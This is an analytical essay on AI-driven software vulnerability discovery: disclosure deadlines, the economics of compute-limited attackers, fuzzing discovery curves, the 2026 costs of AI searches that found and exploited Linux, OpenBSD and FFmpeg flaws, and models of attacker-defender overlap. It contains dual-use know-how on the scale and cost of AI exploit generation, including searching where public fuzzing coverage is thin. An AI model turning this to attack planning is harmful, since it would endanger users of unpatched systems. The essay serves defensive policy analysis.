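# Compute-limited attackers and the race between fast-improving AI and coordinated software defence

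## How software flaws are found, disclosed and fixed, and what limits an attacker

Nearly all software contains mistakes. Some of these, called vulnerabilities or flaws, let an outsider do what the program's designers meant to prevent, such as reading another person's files or taking over the machine. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to cause a chosen effect. For most of the history of computing, only a few experts could find serious vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. AI models now do both, and the cost depends largely on how much computing power they use.

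Defenders also use AI models to find flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its strongest security models. These partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and the owners of what may be millions of machines install it, while an attacker needs no such cooperation.

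### From mistake to installed patch

Software flaws are usually handled through coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company or project that maintains the software, and publishes the details only after a fix or an agreed deadline. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes two older practices that are still in use. In direct disclosure, the finder and the vendor negotiate privately and may tell nobody else. In full disclosure, the finder publishes at once, sometimes without warning the vendor. When many vendors share a flaw, an outside coordinator often steps in. One of the oldest coordinators is CERT/CC, based at Carnegie Mellon University. Its guide, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, defines the aim of coordinated disclosure as reducing the adversary's advantage while a fix is on its way.

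Take a flaw that Google Project Zero, a team at Google that hunts for flaws in widely used software, reports to a vendor. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, in force from 2021 until November 2026, a vendor that released a patch on day 47 would see the details published on day 77. Knowledge and exposure then change like this:

| Step | Day | Who knows of the flaw | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
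| Introduced | Often years earlier | Nobody | Every system running the code, to whoever finds the flaw first |
| Found | Before 0 | The finder, and anyone who has found it separately | The same systems |
| Reported, embargo begins | 0 | The finder, the vendor, sometimes a coordinator | The same systems, to independent finders and to leaks |
| Patch released | 47 | Also anyone who studies what the patch changed | Systems that have not installed it |
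| Details published | 77 | Everyone | Systems that have not installed it, now to less skilled attackers as well |
| Patch installed | Differs by system | Everyone | Nobody on that system, if the patch is sound |

A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker finds before the people who would fix it do. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, use the term more broadly for any vulnerability without a public patch, even if the vendor knows of it. The narrower sense is more useful for thinking about a race, because it marks the period before the defence has started. An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability, usually with a patch, that is still open on unpatched systems. A zero-day can become an n-day earlier than the table suggests. Google Project Zero (2019) considers a public source-code patch to be usually equivalent to public disclosure, since attackers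 study patches to work out which flaws they fix.

An embargo is the agreed period in which those who know of a flaw keep it secret while the vendor prepares a fix. It can fail through a leak, which CERT/CC considers more likely the longer the embargo lasts and the more parties share the secret. It can also fail because someone else finds the same flaw, and those under the embargo find it hard to tell which has happened. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) recounts how Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years. The OpenSSL team took the second report as a sign of a leak and quickly went public. CERT/CC classes the episode as a failure of coordination.

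The install lag is the time between the release of a patch and its installation on a given system. Large organisations test updates before rolling them out, because a bad update can break the systems it was supposed to protect. Some machines never get patched. Schneier notes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that much of the software inside internet-connected devices has no team to update it, and that some of it can't be patched.

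The order of these events matters as much as their speed. In CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories*, the bad sequences include those in which attacks begin before the vendor knows of the flaw, and the good ones include those in which fixes reach users before an exploit becomes public. CERT/CC calculated that if chance alone determined each next event, the vendor would learn of the flaw before any attack in three cases out of four, but users would have the fix before the public heard of the flaw, as coordinated disclosure intends, in fewer than one case in 25. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, cites the security firm Mandiant's figure of minus seven days for the mean time from patch to exploitation, meaning that exploitation began a week before the patch on average. That average can include only flaws that somebody exploited, so it is a poor guide to the typical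 flaw.

### Why ninety days

For over a decade before Google's Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors choose when a flaw would be made public. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. The team then set a 90-day deadline, after which it would publish whether or not a patch existed. Vendors mostly met the deadline. By July 2025, Project Zero had counted 2,131 flaws subject to it, of which it had published 95 without a patch available to users.

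Keeping a flaw secret for ninety days while the vendor fixes it is reasonable only if a second discovery is possible but slow and fairly rare. If others were likely to find the flaw within days, the secrecy would mostly help attackers, whereas the vendor could take as long as it liked over a flaw that nobody else could ever find. Project Zero's stated reason for setting a deadline was that attackers find some of the same flaws often enough to matter.

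Estimates vary of how often different people independently find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had gathered between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the group's stock in a typical 90-day period and 5.76% in a typical year. The exploits had an average life of 6.9 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that this one group's collection is small and may be idiosyncratic. Herr and colleagues got a higher figure from a larger set. Of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in browsers, Android and OpenSSL, 12.7% had two or more independent discoverers, and for Chrome and Android over 60% of the repeat finds came within a month of the first report.

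The studies' figures probably differ because they compared different groups. Herr and colleagues counted duplicates among people who report flaws to the same vendors and probably look in the same places. Ablon and Bogart compared a private stock of flaws with those that became public, and suggest that researchers who keep flaws private and those who report them look for different flaws with different methods. Neither study could count the finders who kept quiet. On either figure, most reported flaws would still go 90 days without a known second finder.

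If other people find a given flaw at a constant average rate of *r* per day, the chance that at least one of them finds it during an embargo of *T* days is 1 − e^(−*rT*), which is close to *rT* when the chance is small. If *r* rises tenfold, a nine-day embargo carries the same risk that a 90-day embargo did before. Cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 offsets only a threefold rise.

There are signs that *r* has risen, though nobody has published a clean measurement. Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, according to Google's *Expanding Transparency*. Some of that increase must come from growth in reports of every kind, because the figure counts duplicates rather than measuring their share of all reports. Anthropic believes that 90-day policies assumed fixes at human speed and a low chance of rediscovery, and that neither assumption still holds, according to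 ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Anthropic and Project Zero are both moving to shorter deadlines, with Project Zero's due to reach 30 days by January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

The convention also relied on exploits being hard to write. Project Zero long argued that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely changed what attackers could do, because turning one of its reports into a practical attack took substantial further work, and anyone with the skill to do it could usually find flaws of their own. That argument depends on skilled people being scarce, so it weakens if attackers can buy that skill by the hour.

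### Attackers limited by people and attackers limited by compute

Security engineers set out these assumptions in a threat model, which describes what the attacker a system must withstand wants, what they can see and do, and which resource they run out of first. For serious software attacks, that resource used to be skilled labour. In Ablon and Bogart's data, the median time to turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit was 22 days, and one exploit in ten took more than 90. But they also found that most of the cost of a zero-day exploit came from scarcity rather than labour. The shortage of people who could do the work probably mattered more than their wages, because it meant few exploits were for sale.

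A compute-limited attacker's output depends on how much computing power it can buy, not on how many experts it employs. The security researcher Heelan, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, argues that defenders should start planning for this attacker now. He expects a group's capacity to depend on how many tokens (the small units of text that a language model reads and writes) it can process over time. He gave two language models from late 2025 a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, and asked for exploits under a range of protections. They produced more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios. As the tasks got harder, spending more tokens kept producing solutions, and his budget ran out before the models stopped finding them. Heelan notes that QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the interpreters inside Chrome and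 Firefox, so the experiment does not show that this pattern holds for the hardest targets.

For a task to become limited by compute in this way, Heelan says, an AI agent must be able to search for solutions without human help and have a fast, accurate and automatic way to check whether they work. Exploit writing meets both conditions, since an agent can test whether an exploit performs the forbidden action. Much of the rest of an intrusion fits less well. Getting into a live network, moving through it, staying there and carrying data out all involve actions that can alert the defender and end the operation, so the attacker cannot do all the searching beforehand in private. Heelan thinks his results show little about those stages. An attacker may therefore have nearly unlimited exploits but too few people or reliable agents to use them.

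The two kinds of attacker differ most in how fast they can grow. A team of experts takes years to double, while a compute budget can double as soon as somebody pays for it. Compute still limits attackers. Schneier expects AI to clear out the obvious flaws first, which would leave subtler ones that take more compute to find.

### Where the comparison with cryptography breaks down

Cryptographers have dealt with compute-limited attackers for decades. They usually claim that reading an encrypted message without the key would take more computation than any plausible attacker could perform. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, and an attacker who can only guess will try half of them on average. For 128 bits that means about 1.7 × 10^38 guesses, which would take about five trillion years on a machine making a billion billion guesses every second. If an attacker's computing power doubles,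 the defender needs to add only one bit to the key to restore the margin.

Unlike cryptography, software has no key length to increase and no established minimum amount of computation for an attack. The minimum in practical cryptography rests on unproven assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, but those assumptions are exact and public, and experts have spent decades trying to break them. Nobody can plausibly estimate the minimum for a web browser. If a defender's search of a certain size finds nothing, that result is evidence only about that method of search. A better model might find next month, with very little compute, what a large search missed. Mathematical proofs about programs can rule out particular kinds of mistake, but they don't show how much compute it would take to find the others.

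Heartbleed was a flaw in an encryption library. The keys were long enough to resist guessing, but Ablon and Bogart note that the flaw could leak private keys, so an attacker did not need to guess them. Schneier stresses that software defenders have an advantage cryptographers lack. Once they find and patch a flaw, attackers can never use it again on the patched systems. Whether that is enough depends on how many flaws remain and who finds them first.

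### Overtaking, and three things that can jump

With no minimum cost of attack, safety depends on how fast defenders are relative to attackers. The crossing point is the time after which attackers can exploit a class of systems faster than defenders can fix it. One question is when growing AI capability will push a class of systems past that point. There is no reason to expect the same date for every class, since some browsers update themselves overnight while some factory controllers can't be patched at all. Another question is whether the risk to a class past that point rises smoothly as models improve or jumps.

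When people disagree about a jump, they may be talking about different quantities. One is model capability. A new model may succeed at tasks that its predecessor always failed, or it may only do the same tasks more cheaply. Another is the number of exposed systems, meaning those that some attacker knows how to break into at a given moment. That number can jump with no change in any model. Herr and colleagues describe a vulnerability as information, which any number of parties can hold at once. When the flaw is in a shared component, a piece of software used inside many products, a single discovery exposes all of those products together.

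Actual losses depend on what attackers choose to do and how many intrusions they can complete, so exposure can rise sharply with little change in losses. Losses can also jump when exposure isn't growing. In March 2017 Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows, and in April an anonymous group published an exploit for it that came from the US National Security Agency. On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, a worm that used the exploit, and it locked computers around the world within a day. The exploit was no better than it had been in April and the number of unpatched machines was presumably falling, so the damage rose because the exploit had been built into a worm.

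## What a compute budget buys in the search for flaws

How much an attacker gains from a bigger compute budget depends on the discovery curve, which is the number of distinct flaws found as a function of search effort. If the curve keeps climbing, whoever uses the most compute will always know of some flaws that nobody else has found. If it flattens early, a modest budget is enough to find nearly everything a given method can find, so more compute adds little.

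### Two laws from fuzzing

Good measurements of the curve exist for fuzzers, tools that feed automatically generated inputs to a program and watch for crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, collected more than four CPU-years of data (a CPU-year is one processor running for a year) from two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. They report two empirical laws. Doubling the machines lets a fuzzer find the same flaws in half the time, but finding each further flaw within a fixed time requires exponentially more machines. If doubling the machines yields one extra flaw in a day, ten extra flaws require ten doublings, or about a thousand times as many machines.

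Each generated input has a small chance of triggering a given flaw, perhaps one in a million for an easy flaw and one in a trillion for a hard one. Doubling the inputs per minute halves the average time needed to find either. But the flaws left after a long search have very small chances of being triggered. If those chances are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in inputs uncovers only about as many new flaws as the previous tenfold increase did.

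Böhme and Falk illustrate this with Google, which was running its fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines. Suppose Google multiplied that fleet by 100, searched for a month, found five critical flaws and fixed them. An attacker running the same fuzzer for a month on 250 million machines, 100 times Google's enlarged fleet, should find at most five more. So searching first protects a defender well, as long as the attacker uses the same tool.

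Böhme and Falk estimated how fleets of different sizes would perform by recording when each discovery occurred in ordinary runs and dividing those times by the number of machines in an imagined fleet. This assumes the machines share their work without any losses, so a real fleet would need more machines than they estimated. They could count known vulnerabilities in only 25 of the programs. For the others, they measured crashes or how much of the code the fuzzer had reached. On the 25 programs with known vulnerability counts, the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97% of the variation in extra flaws found.

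### When a search dries up

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, use a more general curve. After *n* attempts, a searcher finds new flaws at the rate

R = C·*n*^(−α)

Here C is roughly the starting rate, and α measures how much harder each flaw is to find than the one before. Integrating this from attempt N₁ to attempt N₂ gives the total number of flaws found between them:

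S = C/(1 − α) × [N₂^(1−α) − N₁^(1−α)]

When α is above 1, the exponent 1 − α is negative, so the N₂ term shrinks towards zero as the search goes on and the total approaches a ceiling. Lohn and Jackson cite experiments that put α between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzers, which change inputs at random without looking inside the program. From one 18-day run on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, they estimate C at about 85.5 flaws a week. If α is 3, the total is about 36 flaws by day 18 and never reaches 43.

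When α is below 1, the exponent is positive and the total grows without limit. Lohn and Jackson put α at about 0.4 for the people in a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. The exponent is then 0.6, so at large *n* ten times the effort finds about four times as many flaws (10^0.6). If participants find ten flaws in the first week, which Lohn and Jackson take to be typical, the curve gives a total of 107 after a year and 426 after ten years. The average flaw therefore takes 2.5 times as much effort over ten years as over one.

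At exactly 1, the total becomes C·ln(N₂/N₁), and each doubling of effort adds the same number of flaws. Böhme and Falk found this pattern for new flaws. Their fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and build on it, which may be why their rate of finding flaws falls more slowly than that of random fuzzers.

No real program contains infinitely many flaws, as Lohn and Jackson acknowledge, so a curve with α below 1 must eventually bend. They see no sign of that yet in the flaws humans find. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that the supply is essentially unlimited in practice. He relies on Rice's theorem from computing theory, which implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way. A procedure that listed every flaw in any program would have to do that. But the theorem doesn't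 determine how many flaws a particular program has, and that number could be small. Spring recommends distributing patches quickly and building systems that can withstand a successful attack, which makes sense even if the supply is very large rather than unlimited.

Lohn and Jackson also compare two hypothetical AI searchers. The faster one works at ten times the speed of the human hunters, while the more creative one starts at the human rate but has an α ten times smaller. The faster searcher may find more flaws at first, but the more creative one always overtakes it eventually. They conclude that a defender who wants to remove a program's flaws before release may do better with the faster searcher, because a highly creative one keeps finding flaws for years, and attackers can use it too.

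### What flaws cost in 2026

AI companies have started to publish what their searches cost. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe about a thousand runs of an Anthropic model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so a buyer would have had to pay for the whole search.

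The same team spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs on FFmpeg. The model found several important flaws, as well as a 16-year-old one that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed. The security startup depthfirst found 21 previously unknown flaws in FFmpeg for about $1,000, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent found 21 zero-days in FFmpeg for $1,000*.

OpenAI ran a much larger search in mid-October 2026, using an unreleased model on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on Android phones and much of the cloud. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), one group of agents narrowed more than 40 million lines of code to the 7% or so that ordinary users can reach, and a second group produced 2,308 candidate flaws within 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of them on test machines and wrote exploits that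 worked for 948 distinct flaws. Each exploit gives full control of a machine to somebody who already has a limited account on it. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) points out that none is enough by itself to break in from the internet. iTnews' *Low-privileged accounts on unpatched systems as good as root* gives the results of a similar search that OpenAI ran in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

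| Target | Model or agent | Spending | Result | Cost per result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg | depthfirst's agent | About $1,000 | 21 flaws | About $48 | The Next Web |
| OpenBSD | Claude Mythos Preview | Under $20,000 | Several dozen findings | A few hundred dollars | Carlini and colleagues |
| Linux kernel, July | GPT-5.6 Sol | $513,690 | 166 flaws | About $3,090 | iTnews |
| Linux kernel, October | Unreleased OpenAI model | $1,213,430 | 948 flaws with exploits | About $1,280 | Help Net Security |
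| Linux version with less code exposed to attack | OpenAI's system | About $32,936 | 21 exploits | About $1,570 | Infobae |

The rows give the costs of different tasks. For each flaw, depthfirst's agent produced an input that triggers it, whereas OpenAI's October system had to take over a machine with its standard protections switched on, and also wrote a patch. The OpenAI and depthfirst figures cover computing charges but exclude the cost of the people who built the systems and reviewed the results. OpenAI calls its figure an upper bound because it expects better tools to make the process cheaper.

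By the end of the ten-day exercise, 403 of the 948 flaws OpenAI had paid to find were no longer secret. Of these, 61 already had a patch in the main version of the kernel, 43 had one in preparation, and people were discussing the other 299 in public. The average cost was about $2,200 per flaw if only the remaining 545 are counted.

### More tokens, cheaper tokens and better models

Buying more tokens moves a searcher further along the same curve. The cost per flaw can fall because tokens get cheaper or because models improve. With α at 0.4, halving the token price lets a searcher find about 1.5 times as many flaws for the same money. A better model changes the curve itself, and may raise C, lower α, or find kinds of flaw that the old model would have missed at any budget.

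Heelan's experiment of January 2026 tested how using more tokens affects exploit writing. He gave each model ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, at a cost of about $30 a run for Claude Opus 4.5. That was enough for every task except the hardest, which GPT-5.2 solved with 50 million tokens in just over three hours. The winning run cost about $50, or closer to $150 with the other agents working in parallel. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. These results fit what Heelan calls industrialisation, in which tokens limit how much an organisation gets done. But every run started from the same flaw, so the results are little help in estimating how the discovery of flaws scales with tokens. For discovery he cites OpenAI's experience with Aardvark, its flaw-hunting agent, which found more and better flaws as it used more tokens, though this doesn't establish the rate of improvement.

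More spending doesn't always help. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested agents on 100 known Linux kernel flaws. They reproduced 56 at a setting called XHigh and 47 at one called Medium, although XHigh attempts were cheaper on average ($4.0 against $4.7). Every successful XHigh run finished within an hour, so longer runs would probably have gained little. Fresh attempts might have gained more, since these results come from a single attempt per case. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) found no clear relationship between spending and success when agents examined packages, which are small reusable pieces of JavaScript, at an average cost of nine cents each. This is weak evidence against buying more tokens, because the agents spent more on larger packages, so differences in spending partly reflected package size.

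One detail of the Mythos Preview work suggests that language models follow the fuzzers' law if they keep repeating the same search. Carlini and colleagues told each agent to concentrate on a different file, to make it less likely that the agents would find the same flaw hundreds of times. Without that instruction, the agents would presumably have kept rediscovering the easy flaws, as fuzzers do. Giving them different starting points is a simple way to lower α.

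OpenAI's Linux work suggests that a well-organised search is still far from running out of flaws to find. In an early run the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, and human reviewers found that 20 of them had gained control through an unknown flaw other than the one assigned. If agents hit a flaw they weren't looking for one time in ten, many must remain. This is a guess about today's models on one very large program, and α could rise once the flaws they find easily are gone.

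Model costs vary widely. Claude Opus 4.6 costs up to $25 per million output tokens and Mythos Preview $125, while the open model DeepSeek 3.2 handled basic test tasks for less than $0.70 in all, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. Searchers can save money by using the expensive model only for the hard parts. In MDASH, Microsoft's system for finding and fixing flaws, a small model takes up to 90% of the tasks. Microsoft says this costs half as much as its previous best combination. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Says New Cybersecurity AI Model Helps MDASH Score 95.95%* (2026) notes that Microsoft did not disclose the token use behind that figure, and that the benchmark gives the system a description of a known flaw, so it doesn't measure how well the system finds flaws without one. On a separate test of exploit writing, the small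 model scored zero.

In an earlier test, Heelan ran three models 100 times each on code containing one Linux flaw. Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* reports that OpenAI's o3 found it eight times, Claude 3.7 Sonnet three times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never. At those rates, o3 needs 36 runs for a 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet needs 99. Switching from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 therefore helped nearly as much as tripling the number of runs. We can't tell whether more runs would have helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because a model with a 3% success rate would still fail 100 times in a row about one time in 20.

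OpenAI's two Linux searches differed in both budget and model. Between July and October, spending rose by a factor of 2.4 and the number of flaws found by a factor of 5.7, even though developers had been hardening the kernel in the meantime. With α at 0.4, the extra money alone would have raised the count from 166 to about 280. Even if the count had risen in proportion to spending, it would have reached only about 390. The better model probably accounts for much of the rest, though improvements to the surrounding system could have contributed.

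### Security as a spending contest

If spending more tokens finds more flaws, security starts to look like a contest over who spends more. Suppose an attacker and a defender search in the same way and find flaws in the same order, and the defender fixes everything it finds. An attacker who spends less than the defender then finds no unfixed flaws. One who spends twice as much finds about half as many unfixed flaws as the defender fixed if α is 0.4, but almost none if α is 3. Outspending the other side therefore helps most where further searching keeps finding flaws, which seems to be the case for the Linux kernel.

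Defenders have some advantages. One search by a vendor can protect every copy of a program, while rival attackers must each pay for their own search. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) argues that cheap discovery lets defenders process flaws in bulk instead of competing for rare, expensive exploits. But an attacker can spend its whole budget on one neglected program. A government can easily afford a $1.2 million search, which is far beyond the means of most volunteer projects.

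In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek argues that discovery has not become a commodity. He writes for AISLE, which sells its own search tool. Vlcek accepts that shallow flaws are now cheap to find, but notes that the top price brokers pay for an exploit rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to between $7 million and $9 million today. Those prices buy a complete, reliable and exclusive way into a modern phone, which may need several flaws at once. They could have risen because phones got harder to attack or because buyers got richer, even if the cost of simpler exploits collapsed. Contests have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for Linux exploits like those from OpenAI's system, many times what the system spent on each. But those prizes reflect scarcity, so nobody would pay them 948 times.

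Others think that expertise still matters. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) reports around 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, found with the help of language models, but for exploitation the researchers supplied their own techniques and guided the model through the harder steps. OpenAI's October run weakens this objection, because in a sample of 166 exploits, its agents had used ten techniques that were new to outside experts.

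Tooling matters as well. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* credits MDASH, a system that coordinates more than 100 specialised agents, with helping researchers find 16 new flaws in Windows. Someone with the same token budget but no such system would probably do worse. But tooling is software, so once someone has built a good system, others can copy it or have a model write one. Lacking good tooling therefore looks more like a delay than a lasting limit.

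Verification seems a more serious constraint. OpenAI's agents produced their candidates in 12 hours, but the scan and manual analysis took ten days, and the company described sorting the findings as the real challenge. An automatic tool can confirm a memory error by detecting the faulty access, and all 112 flaws that an earlier Anthropic model reported in Firefox were real. But a flaw that shows one customer another customer's records may not cause a crash, so confirming it requires someone who knows what the program was supposed to do. Confirmed flaws still take work to fix. Microsoft's FORGE Lab sent 59 reports to the Linux developers, who had merged 38 fixes by the time *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) appeared.

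This burden falls more heavily on defenders. An attacker needs only one exploit that works, and can test it in private by running it. A defender has to confirm each report, judge how serious it is and avoid overwhelming the people who maintain the code.

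## When attackers and defenders search the same code

An attacker and a defender searching the same code find partly different flaws, so the one that searches further does not necessarily win. The attacker's zero-days are the flaws it has found and defenders have not, so their number depends on the overlap, the share of the attacker's finds that defenders have also found.

### A model with two searchers

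Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, model a program that contains N flaws. Their attacker is any party trying to acquire zero-days in it, and their defender is everyone with an interest in fixing it, counted together. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. An attacker who spends effort A therefore finds min(N, A) flaws, meaning A or N, whichever is smaller, and a defender who spends D finds min(N, D). If the two searches are independent, the chance that the defender missed any given one of the attacker's finds is (N − min(N, D))/N. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of zero-days:

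S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N

When both sides spend the same effort *x*, this becomes *x*(N − *x*)/N. For a program with 100 flaws:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides have searched little of the program, the defender has missed nearly everything the attacker finds, so more searching by both mostly gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once each side has found half the flaws, further searching by both loses the attacker more usable flaws than it gains, because the defender finds many of the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for offensive then defensive, and they also find it in ground invasions, where an invader can choose among the gaps if an army covers only half its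 border but has no gaps to use once the army can cover all of it.

The falling half of the curve is still dangerous. A defender who has found 90 of the 100 flaws faces as many zero-days from an equally successful attacker as a defender who has found 10. Many attackers need only one zero-day, and an attacker who has found just 10 flaws will, on average, have one that the defender with 90 missed.

The number of attackers also matters. Suppose ten attackers search independently, each with the same effort as the defender. At an effort of 10, about 59 flaws are known to at least one attacker but not to the defender, compared with nine when there is a single attacker. The total peaks at about 72, when everyone's effort is near 21, which is an earlier and much higher peak than with a single attacker.

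### Relaxing the assumptions

The easiest assumption to doubt is that attackers and defenders find bugs independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that correlated searches favour the defender, and they suggest that highly optimised tools may produce more correlated finds than people do. But attackers can search where defenders haven't. OSS-Fuzz, a public service that fuzzes open-source programs, reports which code it has covered, so anyone can see what it has missed. An attacker who avoided the defender's finds perfectly would have 10, 50, 10 and 0 zero-days at the four effort levels in the table.

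Some flaws are also easier to find than others, so even searchers working independently tend to find some of the same ones. If each side finds a given flaw with probability *p*, that flaw adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the attacker's expected zero-days. This contribution is largest when *p* is one half and small for flaws that almost everyone or almost nobody finds.

The model also assumes that developers add no new flaws during the search. Suppose both sides have found all 100 and a new release adds 20. Both then search the new code, and if each finds half of its flaws, the attacker has five zero-days. A company with closed code can search it before release, while attackers have no copy. Open-source projects mostly develop in public, so they have less of this advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win in the long run only if defenders can find most of the flaws, and find them faster than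 developers add new ones.

Returns to effort also diminish, as the discovery curve shows. Suppose each unit of effort turns up one flaw at random, which the searcher may already know. An effort of *x* then finds N(1 − e^(−*x*/N)) distinct flaws. Equal efforts of 100 now leave the attacker with 23 zero-days instead of none, and each side needs an effort of about 460 before the expected number falls to one. The number of zero-days still rises and then falls as both sides search more, as Garfinkel and Dafoe also found when they allowed for diminishing returns, but the fall is now slow. If the supply of flaws were effectively unlimited, the number would never fall.

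The assumption of instant repair has the largest consequences. A flaw that the defender knows about is no longer a zero-day, but attackers can use it until somebody installs a patch. If defenders repair only a fraction *f* of what they find, an equal attacker has *x*(N − *fx*)/N usable flaws, which peaks at *x* = N/(2*f*). When *f* is one half or less, the number keeps rising until both sides have found everything, so more searching never helps the defender. With *f* at one half, the four effort levels leave the attacker with 9.5, 37.5, 49.5 and 50 usable flaws.

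### Are flaws sparse or dense?

Which half of the curve a program is on depends on how many flaws it has compared with how hard people search. Security experts disagreed about this long before language models could find flaws, and Ablon and Bogart summarise two positions from 2014. Schneier thought flaws were plentiful, which would mean attackers and defenders rarely find the same ones. Dan Geer thought they were sparse enough for the US government to corner the market by buying them. If Geer is right, each flaw that defenders buy and fix noticeably reduces what attackers can find, whereas if flaws are plentiful, attackers can usually find another. Low overlap between the two sides' finds doesn't prove that flaws are plentiful, because Ablon and Bogart point out that it could also mean flaws are very hard to find.

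The most pessimistic case for dense flaws comes from Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, who asks whether finding and publishing flaws does any good. Publishing a flaw sets off a wave of attacks on machines whose owners haven't patched. Call its cost C_pub. Keeping quiet avoids that cost unless an attacker rediscovers the flaw, which happens with probability *p*. In that case the attacker first exploits it in secret, at a cost of C_priv, and the public wave follows anyway. Publishing is then worthwhile only if

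*p* × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret exploitation does a quarter as much damage as the public wave, *p* must exceed 80%. Rescorla thinks the true figure is far lower. If searching were using up the supply of flaws, people would find fewer in a program version as it ages. He looked for this decline in a public database as it stood in May 2003, and found no significant trend in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Even an analysis biased towards finding depletion gave flaws a half-life of around three years (the paper gives both 2.5 and 3.5).

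The rate of discovery could hold steady even as fewer flaws remained, if more people searched each year or their tools improved. Rescorla acknowledges this problem and had no separate measure of search effort. He also limits his conclusion to the routine publication of familiar kinds of flaw, leaves open whether automatic discovery is worthwhile, and notes that faster patching would strengthen the case for disclosure. His account corresponds to the far left of the curve in the two-searcher model, where defenders find so few of the flaws that their work barely affects what attackers have.

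### How often people find the same flaw

Studies of rediscovery measure overlap more directly. Ablon and Bogart found that a median of 5.76% of a stock of exploits became public each year when the holder cleared out the public ones annually. The yearly figures varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points. The rate also depends heavily on how often the holder clears the stock. With no clearing, about 40% of the stock had become public over the 14 years. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months and another quarter more than nine and a half years, and no characteristic of a flaw reliably predicted how long its exploit would last.

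Lawfare observes that how often zero-days become public doesn't quite measure what most concerns critics, because a rival government that finds the same flaw will probably keep it secret.

The 12.7% rediscovery rate that Herr and colleagues reported leaves out minor flaws and combines quite different projects. The rates were 3.5% for OpenSSL, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, although the OpenSSL figure rests on two flaws out of 57. An earlier version of the study put the rates for both browsers about three percentage points higher, partly because Google's automatic testing system filed some of the Chrome duplicates. Duplicates show up only between the first report and the patch, since few people report a flaw that already has a fix. A project that repairs flaws quickly will therefore appear to have less rediscovery.

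Some flaws have far more finders than chance would explain. If all Chrome flaws were equally easy to find and stayed open equally long, about 6% of the rediscovered ones would have had two or more duplicates. The actual share was about 20% for Chrome and around 30% for Firefox and Android. Herr and colleagues suggest that the rediscovered flaws may be shallower. Figures they obtained from Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, fit this explanation. In that data, the most severe flaws had duplicates 16.9% of the time, compared with 28.1% for the next level down.

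There is little evidence about governments' stocks of software flaws. In a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, one of five serious flaws had already been found by somebody else and patched. Herr and colleagues warn against reading much into that 20%, because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock leaked.

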